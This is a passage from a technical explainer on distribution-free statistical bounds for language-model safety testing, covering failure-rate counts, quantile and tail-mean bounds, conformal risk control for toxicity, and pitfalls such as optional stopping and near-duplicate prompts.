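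Published figures often come with both a lower and an upper bound, each allowed an error of $\delta/2$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, so its draws are repeated answers and not phrasings. Under this convention, 59 passes give an upper bound of 6.1% instead of 5.0%, and a 5% bound takes 72 draws. A team that needs only an upper bound can use the one-sided version, which takes thirteen fewer draws.

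A test plan that allows some failures is usually worth the extra draws. Suppose a customer will accept the summarising tool if the team can show, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of phrasings fail. Suppose also that the true failure rate is 1%, so the tool should pass.

| Failures allowed | Draws needed for a 5% bound | Chance that a tool with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
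| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% |

All four designs give the customer the same guarantee, that a tool which fails on more than 5% of phrasings will pass at most 5% of the time. But a team that tests only 59 phrasings, the minimum, will reject a good tool almost half the time.

### From failure rates to quantiles

The same counting argument can bound the share of scores below a given threshold, which is a failure rate, or the score at a given share, which is a quantile. For example, suppose we sort the sample from lowest to highest and claim that the 10% quantile is no lower than the fifth-lowest score. The claim is false only if fewer than five draws scored at or below the quantile. Each draw does so with probability at least 10%, so the chance of error is at most the binomial probability of four or fewer such draws when that probability is exactly 10%.

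With 100 sampled phrasings, the fifth-lowest score has at most a 2.4% chance of being above the 10% quantile, so it is a valid 95% lower bound on that quantile. For the sixth-lowest score, that chance can reach 5.8%, which is over the 5% limit. The tenth-lowest score, the obvious estimate of the 10% quantile, can be too high 45% of the time. Because ranks are whole numbers, the team can't get exactly 95% confidence, and here it gets 97.6%.

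The Clopper–Pearson figures give the same answer. Four scores lie below the fifth-lowest, and four failures in a hundred give a bound of 8.9%, which is under 10%. Five scores lie below the sixth-lowest, and five failures give a bound of 10.2%, which is over 10%.

Statisticians call such bounds *tolerance limits*, and this way of getting them from ranked data goes back to Samuel Wilks in the 1940s. They have become popular in nuclear engineering because they are simple and suit established regulatory frameworks, according to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*. An engineer runs an accident simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and takes the highest result as an upper limit on the 95th percentile.

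That limit can be very cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tried the method on a case where the true 95th percentile was 1.645. The highest of 59 runs gave 2.313, about 41% too high. The third-highest of 124 runs, which carries the same confidence, gave 2.034, about 24% too high. For prompts the error is in the other direction, so the lowest of 59 scores will usually be well below the 5% quantile, and the third-lowest of 124 will usually be closer to it. The gap depends on how the scores are distributed.

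### A band for every threshold at once

Each bound so far covers one threshold or one rank, which the team has to choose before it looks at the scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold together. Write $\hat F(t)$ for the share of the sample that scores $t$ or lower, and $F(t)$ for the share of the population. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$F(t)\;\le\;\hat F(t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

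Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a version with an unspecified constant in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. Massart's one-sided result came with a mild restriction on $\delta$. Reeve (2024) removed this restriction in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*.

The inequality lets the team plot the whole curve, choose any threshold after seeing it, and quote the bound there. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound quantiles, averages and tail means from a single set of simulations, without dividing $\delta$ among them.

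The drawback of the DKW band is that its margin stays the same however few draws fail. For a hundred draws and 95% confidence, the margin is 12.2 percentage points. If four of the hundred score below 0.5, the DKW bound on the failure rate is 16.2%, compared with 8.9% from counting. If none do, the DKW bound is still 12.2%. Because the margin exceeds 10 points, the band can't give a lower bound above zero on the 10% quantile from this sample, whereas counting gives the fifth-lowest score as a lower bound.

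The band gives no information about the lowest 5% until its margin shrinks to 5 percentage points, which takes 600 draws. At that point its lower bound on the 5% quantile is only the sample minimum, which counting can use as a bound with just 59 draws. With 600 draws, counting can use the 21st-lowest score instead. The band's disadvantage grows as the tail gets thinner, because for a share $q$ it needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/(2q^2)$ draws, while counting needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/q$. For the lowest 1%, the band needs 14,979 draws, compared with 299 for counting.

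A constant margin is wider than necessary in the tail because the sample curve fluctuates much less there than in the middle. If each draw falls below a threshold with probability $p$, the share of $n$ draws that do so has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 600 draws, that is 2.0 points at the median, 0.9 points where $p$ is 5%, and 0.4 points where $p$ is 1%. A margin of 5 points is therefore about two and a half standard deviations at the median, which is reasonable for a guarantee that has to hold everywhere, but more than twelve where $p$ is 1%. Other bands narrow towards the ends, and they matter most for bounding tail means.

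Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, compared the methods on a model that labels objects in photographs. In each of 1,000 trials, they used each method with 500 photographs to choose one of 500 model settings and bound its 90th-percentile loss. The bound averaged 0.166 with counting and 0.287 with DKW, while the true values for the chosen settings were 0.132 and 0.150. To account for this choice, they divided $\delta$ by 500, which raises the DKW margin to 9.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10% tail they were measuring.

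When the target was a range of quantiles, whether a band did better than counting in this experiment depended on the band's shape. For the average over the quantiles from 85% to 95%, Snell and colleagues applied counting at ten levels, each with a tenth of the permitted error, and got a guarantee of 0.189. A single band of constant width gave 0.581, while bands that narrow towards the ends gave between 0.182 and 0.189.

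### What breaks the count

All these bounds assume that the draws are independent and that the team chose the threshold and the number of draws in advance, which readers can't verify from a table of scores.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores can weaken the guarantee. Lowering it below the sample minimum is harmless, because the zero-failure bound already covers every such threshold. The guarantee weakens when the team compares several claims and publishes the most flattering one. From ten draws, it could state that at most 25.9% of phrasings score below the lowest sampled score, or that at most 39.4% score below the second-lowest. When scores don't tie, each claim is false 5% of the time, but at least one of them is false 7.8% of the time. Considering more ranks raises that figure.

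The simplest remedy is to write down the threshold or the rank before drawing. A team that wants several thresholds can list them all and divide $\delta$ among them. With ten thresholds at 0.5% each, bounding a failure rate at 5% takes 104 draws with zero failures, far fewer than the 600 draws for DKW. If the team can't say in advance which thresholds will matter, it can explore one sample and then count failures on a fresh one, or accept the wider DKW band.

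Stopping when the result looks good is harder to notice, because each look at the data seems harmless. Nazeri and colleagues plot the Clopper–Pearson bounds as answers accumulate, and the bounds jump whenever a harmful answer appears. A team with 58 passes and no failures has an upper bound just over 5%. Another pass would bring the bound below 5%, while a failure would raise it to 7.8%. The team may be tempted to stop after the pass but keep testing after the failure.

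Suppose the team does that, drawing until the 95% bound first reaches 5%, and the true failure rate is slightly more than 5%. It can stop after 59 draws with no failures, after 93 with one, after 124 with two, and so on. The chance that it has published a false bound is 4.8% by 59 draws, 7.5% by 93, 9.3% by 124 and 10.6% by 153, and it keeps rising as long as the team keeps drawing.

Fixing the number of draws in advance solves this, and Budde and colleagues set up their simulations that way. A team that wants the option to stop early can decide in advance when to check the results and split $\delta$ between the checks. For example, it could accept the tool if none of the first 72 phrasings fail, and otherwise continue to 110 and accept if at most one of the 110 fails. Each check has an error probability of at most 2.5%, so the total is at most 5%.

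Near-duplicate phrasings inflate the apparent sample size. Suppose a paraphrasing model produces twelve distinct rewordings and then four trivial edits of each, and the five versions always pass or fail together. Counting all 60 passes as independent gives a bound of 4.9% on the failure rate, but only twelve results are independent, so the correct bound is 22.1%. Real near-duplicates won't agree perfectly, so the right figure lies between the two, but the team can't determine it from the scores of a single batch.

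The team can get independent phrasings by requesting each one separately, with the same settings and no memory of earlier requests, and keeping every result, including repeats. Deleting similar phrasings would change the population, because if a third of users type the same words, independent draws should contain those words about a third of the time. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for certifying language models, in which programs sample every prompt independently from a declared distribution. If the phrasings already exist in groups, and the groups are independent of one another, the team can pick one phrasing at random from each group and count each group as one draw. The bound then covers a population in which one first draws a group and then a phrasing from it.

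## Bounding the average of the worst cases

Counting can show that at most 5% of messages lead to a loss above 0.40, but it gives no limit on how large those losses are. Suppose the team is choosing between two instructions for its summarising tool. With either one, 95% of customers' messages have a loss of 0.40 or less, spread in the same way. The other 5% have a loss of 0.45 with instruction A and a loss of 1, meaning a worthless summary, with instruction B. The 95% loss quantile is 0.40 for both, and the average losses differ by less than 0.03, but the tail mean over the worst 5% is 0.45 for A and 1 for B.

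For this reason *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms from language models, uses the tail mean over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure for comparing models. It calculates this figure directly from its test prompts, so the result describes those prompts and doesn't bound the tail mean for others.

The tail mean also limits the average loss of any sufficiently large group. If it is at most 0.5 over the worst 10% of messages, no group of customers who send at least 10% of the messages can have an average loss above 0.5. The team doesn't need to know who the groups are. Snell and colleagues use the tail mean this way in a fairness experiment, following a proposal by Williamson and Menon.

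When every answer is simply right or wrong, the tail mean provides no information beyond the failure rate. If 2% of messages have a loss of 1 and the rest have no loss, the tail mean over the worst 5% is 2/5, or 0.4. The tail mean is worth the extra work only when some failures are worse than others.

### Quantile Risk Control

The method of Snell and colleagues, Quantile Risk Control, bounds many summaries of the loss with one calculation. Let $F^{-1}(p)$ be the loss quantile at level $p$. A *quantile-based risk measure* is a weighted average of these quantiles,

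$$R_\psi=\int_0^1 \psi(p)\,F^{-1}(p)\,dp,$$

where the weights $\psi(p)$ are never negative and total 1.

| Measure | Weighting |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 at every level |
| 95% quantile | All the weight at $p=0.95$ |
| Tail mean, worst 5% | 20 for levels above 0.95, and 0 below |
| Average of the quantiles from 85% to 95% | 10 between those levels, and 0 elsewhere |

The calculation has four steps:

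1. Sort the $n$ sampled losses from smallest, $X_{(1)}$, to largest, $X_{(n)}$.
2. Give each rank a number $b_i$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least a share $b_i$ of the population has a loss of $X_{(i)}$ or less, for all ranks at once.
3. Build an upper bound on the whole quantile function. At level $p$, the bound is the smallest sampled loss whose $b_i$ is at least $p$. At levels above $b_n$, where no sampled loss qualifies, it is the largest possible loss.
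4. Integrate this bound against the chosen weighting.

The numbers $b_i$ depend only on the rank, the sample size and $\delta$, because the share of the population at or below the $i$-th smallest sampled loss follows the same probability distribution for every continuous loss. Ties can only make the bound more conservative.

If the bound on the quantile function holds, the bounds derived from it hold for every weighting of the quantiles, so the team can choose the measure after seeing the data. *Prompt Risk Control* applies the same bounds to choosing a prompt.

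### Why the largest possible loss matters

Suppose the team tests one instruction on 1,000 messages, and the worst 100 losses all equal 0.4, so the observed tail mean over the worst 10% is 0.4. At 95% confidence, the one-sided DKW band has a margin of 0.039, so up to 3.9% of the population could have losses above 0.4, the largest loss in the sample.

Since the sample gives no information about how large those losses are, the bound has to set them to the maximum, which is 1. They fill 39% of the worst 10%. The remaining 61% gets the observed value of 0.4, and the bound on the tail mean is

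$$0.61\times 0.4+0.39\times 1 \approx 0.63.$$

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give the general formula. For a tail share $q$, a margin $\varepsilon$ smaller than $q$, and a largest possible loss $M$, the bound is

$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{q}\Big)\,\hat C_{q-\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{q}\,M,$$

where $\hat C_{q-\varepsilon}$ is the observed mean of the worst share $q-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $q$, only $M$ is left. With 1,000 messages the team therefore gets no information from this band about the worst 3%.

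The bound depends heavily on $M$. If the same losses came from a scale that runs to 10, the bound would be about 4.1 instead of 0.63. With no maximum, it would be infinite. The maximum has to come from the scoring rule, not the sample. If the team used its largest observed loss, 0.4, as $M$, the bound would equal the observed tail mean and leave no margin for error.

Bounding the average of the worst cases requires a limit only at the bad end of the scale. Budde and colleagues bound the mean of the lowest 30% of outcomes for simulated quantities that can't fall below zero but have no known maximum. For the number of draws needed to complete a set of coupons, 1,000 simulations gave an interval from 7.28 to 9.21 for this tail mean and from 11.82 to infinity for the ordinary mean. A team working with scores instead of losses likewise needs a minimum score, usually zero.

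With a band of constant width, thin tails require much larger samples. If the team raises its sample to 100,000 messages and studies the worst 1%, the margin falls to 0.39 percentage points. That is still 39% of the tail, so the bound stays at 0.63, even though the tail now contains 1,000 messages instead of 100.

Other inequalities do benefit from those extra messages. Brown proved one for continuous losses in 2007, and Pariente and Indelman restate it. Its margin depends on $qn$, the expected number of draws in the tail. It gives a worse bound than the band for the original sample (0.85) but a better one for the larger sample (0.54). *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a version whose margin also shrinks when the tail mean is small. The unknown tail mean appears on both sides of that inequality, so one has to solve for it to get a usable number.

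### Bands that narrow in the tail

Snell and colleagues get better results by choosing the $b_i$ differently. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* bound sets $b_i$ to $i/n$ minus a constant, and the DKW inequality gives a simple formula for almost the same constant. The *Berk–Jones* bound gives every rank the same small probability of error, chosen so that the chance of an error at one or more ranks is $\delta$. The resulting band is narrow near the ends and somewhat wider near the median.

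In the example with 1,000 messages, a cautious version of the Berk–Jones idea divides the 5% error equally among the 1,000 ranks. Then $b_n$ is $0.00005^{1/1000}$, or 0.990, so at most 1% of the population can have losses above the sample maximum, compared with 3.9% for the constant band. This lowers the bound on the tail mean from 0.63 to 0.46. The exact Berk–Jones calculation accounts for the dependence between ranks, so its bound is at least as tight.

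A *truncated* Berk–Jones bound drops the ranks that don't affect the measure. For the worst 10%, it can drop the lowest ranks and assign all the permitted error to the upper ones. To use it, the team has to decide before seeing the data which part of the distribution matters.

Snell and colleagues also bounded the tail mean over the worst 10% in their experiment on labelling photographs. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials.

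| Method | Guaranteed tail mean | Actual tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| DKW at 50 separate quantile levels | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Counting at 50 separate quantile levels | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The formula for the constant band explains the first two rows. With $\delta$ divided among the 500 settings, the margin of 9.6 percentage points covers 96% of a 10% tail, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov guarantee is nearly the maximum loss. Dividing $\delta$ again among 50 quantile levels raises the margin to 11.5 points, which is more than the whole tail. The DKW guarantee is then 1 for every setting and gives no basis for choosing among them. The settings selected with it had an actual tail mean more than twice as high as the others.

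Even the best guarantee is about twice the actual tail mean, mostly because the sample is small and there are many settings. With $\delta$ divided by 500, a sample of 500 can't rule out that 1.8% of photographs have losses above the sample maximum, and these would make up 18% of the tail. If their losses were all 1 and the rest of the tail averaged 0.207, the tail mean would already be about 0.35.

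No method's bound on the tail mean failed in any of the 1,000 trials, although $\delta=0.05$ allowed about 50 failures. Snell and colleagues explain that distribution-free bounds must also hold for harder loss distributions, and that dividing $\delta$ among settings with similar losses is overly cautious.

Choosing a setting by its tail performance can also worsen average performance. On CIFAR-100, a test of recognising objects in small images, choosing by the tail mean instead of the mean lowered the guaranteed tail mean from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the guaranteed mean loss from 0.156 to 0.353. A team that would accept worse average performance only for a large improvement in the tail should check both figures.

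### Tuning a cut-off on a calibration sample

If the bound is too high, the team can change the system until the bound is acceptable. *Conformal* methods do this by using a calibration sample to set a cut-off that has a guarantee for new cases.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) limit how toxic a model's responses can be. The model generates several candidate responses to each prompt, and a program rates their toxicity. The system may return only responses rated below a cut-off, $\lambda$. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses that pass, or zero if none pass and the system gives no answer.

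Raising $\lambda$ lets more responses through, so the loss never falls as $\lambda$ rises. The method therefore raises $\lambda$ as far as it can while an upper confidence bound on the tail mean stays at or below the target. The guarantee holds even if the program's ratings disagree badly with human ratings, but the system will then reject more responses.

The guarantee is that the tail mean meets the target with probability $1-\delta$ over draws of the calibration sample. Chen and colleagues offer DKW and Berk–Jones versions, which are valid for any sample size. They prefer a third version based on a normal approximation, but their theorem for it holds only in the limit as the sample grows.

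The distinction can matter even with a sample of 1,000. Suppose 0.2% of the population has a loss of 1, 9.8% has a loss of 0.4, and the rest have losses of 0.35 or less. The true mean over the worst 10% is 0.412. The sample misses all the losses of 1 about 13.5% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives an upper bound of at most 0.408, which is below the true value. The bound therefore fails at least 13.5% of the time, when it should fail at most 5%. Spreading each value slightly, to meet the theorem's requirement of a continuous distribution, would change little.

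The experiments used 10,000 prompts and Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and the inexpensive ratings came from a copy retrained on biased data. All three versions kept the tail mean at or below the target on held-out prompts. The preferred version came closest to the target and needed the fewest responses per prompt, and its advantage was larger in thinner tails. But Chen and colleagues repeated this version only 15 times, which is too few to check a 95% confidence level. A method that failed 10% of the time would still pass all 15 independent trials about 21% of the time.

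### Guarantees for the next case

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, control the tail mean of the next loss without a separate confidence level. They start from a formula for the tail mean over the worst share $q$:

$$\text{CVaR}_q(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{q}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. The minimum occurs when $t$ is the quantile at which the tail begins, and any other $t$ gives a value at least as high. So if we replace every loss $L$ by $t+(L-t)_+/q$, the ordinary average of the new values is an upper bound on the tail mean.

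The method adds one imaginary loss at the maximum to the calibration sample, averages the converted losses, and accepts a cut-off if the average is at or below the target. In the example with 1,000 messages, suppose the team fixed $t=0.4$ in advance. Every observed loss converts to 0.4, and the maximum loss of 1 converts to $0.4+0.6/0.1=6.4$. The average is $(1{,}000\times 0.4+6.4)/1{,}001$, or 0.406.

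This is far below 0.63 or 0.46, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over repeated draws of both the calibration sample and the next case, so a particular calibration sample can still lead to a cut-off whose tail mean is above the target. Yeh and colleagues call the bound "certain" because it has no $\delta$, but it doesn't guarantee that any one deployed system meets the target.

The losses must also be exchangeable, and each must move in only one direction as the cut-off rises. The second condition doesn't fit a choice among ten wordings, because wordings, unlike cut-offs, have no natural order.

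The other contribution is a method for training the model and setting the cut-off together. Each training step splits a batch of data in two, uses one half to set the cut-off, and uses the other to adjust the model to perform better with that cut-off. After training, a fresh calibration sample sets the final cut-off, which keeps the guarantee valid.

Neither experiment used a language model. One controlled a tail mean in a system that predicted electricity prices and decided when to charge a battery. Joint training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over setting the cut-off after training, while keeping the tail mean of financial losses at or below its target. Yeh and colleagues assumed a maximum loss for this experiment based on the largest losses in their training and validation data. The other experiment controlled the average share of diseased pixels that a model missed in gut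 images, and joint training reduced false positives by 23% to 42%.

### Guarantees over time

Exchangeability fails if users change what they ask or adapt to the system's defences. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and adjusts the cut-off after every round.

Their method tracks two numbers, the cut-off $\lambda_t$ and an estimate $c_t$ of the loss at which the tail begins. After observing the loss $R_t$ in round $t$, it calculates $c_t+(R_t-c_t)_+/q$, the same conversion that Yeh and colleagues use. It makes the cut-off stricter if the result is above the target and looser if it is below. It then updates $c_t$ using all the losses so far.

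For any sequence of bounded losses, even one that an adversary chooses, the tail mean of the $T$ observed losses is at most the target plus $C/\sqrt{T}$, where $C$ is a constant. This guarantee is deterministic, but it covers the whole sequence, not any single round. It can still hold after a run of terrible early responses if enough good ones follow.

The constant in the bound is large. With the published constants and the settings from the toxicity experiment (a target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of responses), the bound guarantees a tail mean below 0.2 only after about 25,000 rounds. For the first few hundred rounds, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

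Actual performance was much better than this. Using Llama 3.2 3B and the same kind of simulated human ratings, Chen and colleagues tested a stable stream of responses, one that grew steadily more toxic, and one with sudden jumps. The tail mean stayed close to the target in all three. A fixed cut-off, set from the first 1,000 samples with their 2025 method, also met the target but kept the tail mean well below it, so the online method's advantage was rejecting fewer acceptable responses.

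They also used the method to divide money between US shares and government bonds, using market data from 1991 to 2025. The tail mean over 180-day windows stayed near its target for most of the period but rose modestly during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence after 2020. The tail mean can exceed the target over short windows because the guarantee applies only to the full sequence.

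A portfolio's loss is known at the end of each day, but applying the method to a language model requires a trusted rating of the response in every round. A team that relies on human raters would have to keep paying them for as long as the tool is in use.

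## Guarantees for the next prompts to arrive

Bounds on failure rates, quantiles and tail means describe a whole prompt population. A team about to launch its summarising tool may care more about the next prompts to arrive, whether one message or the first week's thousand. *Conformal prediction* gives guarantees for those prompts and requires only that the tested and future prompts be exchangeable.

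### One fact about ranks

Suppose the team has scored 20 phrasings and a 21st is on its way. If the 21 scores are exchangeable and none tie, the newest is equally likely to be the lowest, the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest. With $n$ tested phrasings, it falls below the $k$-th lowest of them only if it is among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$. Therefore

$$P(\text{next score}\ge k\text{-th lowest of } n)\;\ge\;1-\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

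After 20 phrasings have been scored, the next score has a 95.2% probability of being at least as high as the lowest so far, and a 90.5% probability of being at least as high as the second-lowest. A 95% lower bound above zero requires at least 19 scores, so with ten, the only 95% lower bound is zero.

The argument works for any number that the team calculates in the same way for every case. For a multiple-choice question, the number can be one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The team calculates this for calibration questions with known answers and takes one of the highest values as a cut-off. For a new question, the team calculates the same number for each option and returns every option whose value is no higher than the cut-off. This *prediction set* contains the correct option with the chosen probability, say 90%, even if the model's probabilities are poor,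 which only makes the sets larger.

### An average over samples

The 95.2% figure is an average over all possible samples of 20 phrasings, and the team has only one sample. That sample's *coverage* is the share of the population that scores at or above the bound it gives. If the $n$ draws are independent and scores are continuous, the coverage of the $k$-th lowest score follows a Beta$(n+1-k,\,k)$ distribution, whatever the population. This is because the share of the population below a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such shares follows a Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$ distribution, and coverage is one minus that share.

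For the lowest score, the zero-failure formula applies again, and coverage is below $c$ with probability $c^n$.

| Coverage | Chance that the lowest of 20 scores has less |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 86.1% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.2% |

More than a third of teams would therefore have coverage below 95%, and one in twenty would have coverage below 86.1%, the level a tolerance limit would guarantee with 95% confidence.

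Coverage varies less from sample to sample when the sample is larger. With 999 phrasings, the 50th-lowest score has an average coverage of 95% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for the lowest of 20. The average guarantee suits a company that draws fresh phrasings for each of several hundred products, because good and bad samples balance out. It is less suitable for a team that tests once and relies on the result for a year, because no other samples offset a bad one.

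### Hundreds of future prompts

Suppose the team has tested $n$ prompts and expects $m$ more. None of the new ones falls below the sample minimum if the lowest of all $n+m$ scores is among those already tested. With exchangeable, continuous scores, the lowest is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If a team has tested 100 prompts, there is a 50% chance that none of the next 100 scores below the lowest score in the test. The chance is 10% for the next 900. To be 95% sure that no new prompt scores below that minimum, the team must test 19 times as many prompts as it expects to receive, or 17,100 for a batch of 900.

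The chances that each future prompt stays above the sample minimum aren't independent, because all the prompts are compared with the same minimum. If that minimum happens to be very low, all the new prompts are likely to stay above it. Each one does so with probability 100/101, and multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent gives 37% for 100 prompts and about 0.01% for 900, which are both too low.

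The same reasoning can also limit how many future prompts score below the sample minimum. At least $j$ of them do so exactly when the $j$ lowest of all $n+m$ scores are all new. With 100 tested prompts and 900 future ones, the probability of this is 4.5% for $j=29$. The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most 28 of the 900 will score below the sample minimum, but only 10% confident that none will.

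### The tail mean of a future batch

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extends this counting from ranks to tail means. The sorted losses from $n$ tests divide the loss scale into $n+1$ intervals, with the smallest and largest possible losses at the ends. If the draws are independent and don't tie, every possible combination of counts of $m$ future losses in the intervals is equally likely.

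For example, two tested losses divide the scale into three intervals, and two future losses can fall into these intervals in six ways. Each way corresponds to one ordering of the tested and future losses along the scale, so each has probability 1/6. The top interval is empty in three of the six, so it is empty with probability 1/2, which matches $n/(n+m) = 2/4$.

The method then has three steps:

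1. For each way of filling the intervals, round every future loss up to the top of its interval.
2. Calculate the tail mean of the rounded batch.
3. Take the smallest value that at least a share $1-\delta$ of these tail means don't exceed.

For large samples there are too many ways to list, so the method draws some at random.

In the earlier example, the worst 100 of 1,000 tested messages all had a loss of 0.4. Five or more of the next 1,000 messages can have losses above 0.4 only if the five highest of all 2,000 losses are new, which has a probability of 3.1%. So with at least 95% confidence, at most four new losses exceed 0.4. Setting those four to 1 and the other 96 of the worst 100 new losses to 0.4 gives an upper bound of 0.424 on the average loss of the worst 10% of new messages.

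The bands of the previous section gave higher figures for the whole population, 0.63 and 0.46, because they bound every quantile at once. The lower figure here doesn't depend on the batch being small. A team that decided in advance to use only the highest tested loss could say that at most 0.3% of the population exceeds it, which bounds the population's tail mean at 0.418.

The theorem of Shi and colleagues gives the probability, over draws of both the tested cases and the batch, that the batch's tail mean stays within the bound. An unlucky draw of tested cases can therefore affect every batch the team later compares with them. As the batch grows, the guarantee becomes a bound on the population's tail mean.

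The experiments used medical images, photographs and Reddit comments, not prompts. In the photograph experiment, a system labelled the objects in each picture, and the loss was the share of objects it missed. Each method used 200 calibration pictures to set a cut-off intended to keep the tail mean over the worst 20% of the next 500 pictures at or below 0.4, with 90% confidence. The table covers 1,000 trials.

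| Method | Trials that met the target | Average distance from the target | Labels per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 100% | 0.325 | 6.8 |
| Normal approximation | 84.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 95.9% | 0.082 | 3.3 |

Chen, Shen and colleagues preferred the normal-approximation version in 2025. It also fell short of 90% in the other two tasks, which confirms that its large-sample theorem can't be relied on with 200 cases. The new method came much closer to the target than Berk–Jones and returned about half as many labels.

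### Why one user's prompt is different

Conformal guarantees also average over prompts. Suppose 90% of customers send short messages and 10% send long technical ones. A bound that holds for every short message and half of the technical ones has 95% coverage, but it fails half the time for the customers who send technical messages.

Such a customer would like a bound $L(x)$ that holds with 95% probability for her own prompt $x$. No distribution-free method can give a useful bound of this kind for every prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) credits this impossibility result to Vovk and to Barber and colleagues.

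The earlier proof about the true minimum also works for a single prompt. If one message in a million is the customer's prompt, a sample of 1,000 messages misses it 99.9% of the time. If the model always scored zero on her prompt, a valid $L(x)$ would have to be zero at least 95% of the time. A model that does well on her prompt gives different results only in the 0.1% of samples that include it, so $L(x)$ must still be zero at least 94.9% of the time.

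This argument doesn't apply to larger groups, because the sample contains them. If technical messages make up 10% of a sample of 1,000, the team has about 100 of them and can calculate a separate bound from their ranks.

Ye and colleagues let the cut-off vary with measured features of the prompt. Their system samples several answers to a question, rates them with a separate verifier model, and returns those within the cut-off to try to include at least one correct answer. The cut-off is a formula such as $\beta_0+\beta_1T+\beta_2T^2$, where $T$ is the question's estimated difficulty. They fit the coefficients to calibration questions.

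The method guarantees coverage averaged over questions, under every non-negative weighting that the same formula can express, but not coverage for each question. If the features mark which group a question belongs to, a weighting can isolate one group, so the guarantee holds within each group. A quadratic in $T$ can't isolate a narrow range of difficulty or a single question.

In a simulation with a 90% target and ten levels of difficulty, a single cut-off covered 90.2% of questions overall but only 57.4% at the worst level. The feature-based cut-off covered 90.3% overall and 88.7% at the worst level. On GSM8K, with Llama 3 8B and a 95% target, the feature-based cut-off raised coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups from 79.9% to 88.5% and reduced the average number of answers returned from 4.73 to 2.35. Coverage in that group was still below 95%, but this doesn't contradict the theorem,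 because a quadratic can't represent membership in one of the five groups.

The results were weaker on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With an 80% target, the main version covered 76.2%. It shortens each returned set by stopping at the best accepted answer, but the theorem applies to the full set, which may explain the shortfall. A version that keeps the full set and adds a safety margin covered 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse of two groups. A separate theorem for the added margin holds at a stated confidence level over calibration samples, but it applies to average coverage over all questions, not to coverage within groups.

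### How many answers before an unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to repeated use of the same prompt. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer comes at the thousandth attempt on average. The method predicts a number $L(x)$ for each prompt $x$, aiming for the first unsafe answer to come no earlier than attempt $L(x)$ for 90% of prompts.

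Many prompts produce no unsafe answer within any practical number of attempts, so Davidov and colleagues can't just observe the waiting times and rank them. They first train a model to predict the waiting time from the prompt. For each calibration prompt, they then use a weighted coin toss to decide whether to generate answers up to a predicted limit or none at all.

They set the odds of each toss before generating any answers, to get the most precise estimate from a given budget. If a prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection is selected, it counts four times, to make up for similar prompts that were not. With these weights, they estimate how often the predictions are too high and choose the highest predictions for which the estimate stays at or below 10%.

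The guarantee holds with confidence $1-\delta$ over the data, so it is stronger than one that holds only on average over samples. But the guaranteed level is 90% minus a margin that grows with the largest weight. By the published formula, the margin is at least 3.2 percentage points with about 19,900 calibration prompts and 95% confidence. If the limit on attempts per prompt is ten times the average budget, the margin can reach 17.6 points, which lowers the guarantee to about 72%.

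Actual coverage was much closer to the target, staying near 90% at every budget over five runs. The experiment used the first halves of 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic output. Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions, and the Detoxify classifier classified each as toxic or not. A simpler design, which ignored the prompt when setting the number of completions to generate, gave invalid and highly variable bounds at small budgets.

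The guarantee concerns what Detoxify labels as toxic, so the classifier's errors carry over to the result. It also covers prompts only on average, and Davidov and colleagues warn against using it for groups of prompts selected by their bounds. If a team drops its other safety checks for the prompts with the highest $L(x)$, more than 10% of those prompts may produce an unsafe answer too early.

### Scores that take paraphrases into account

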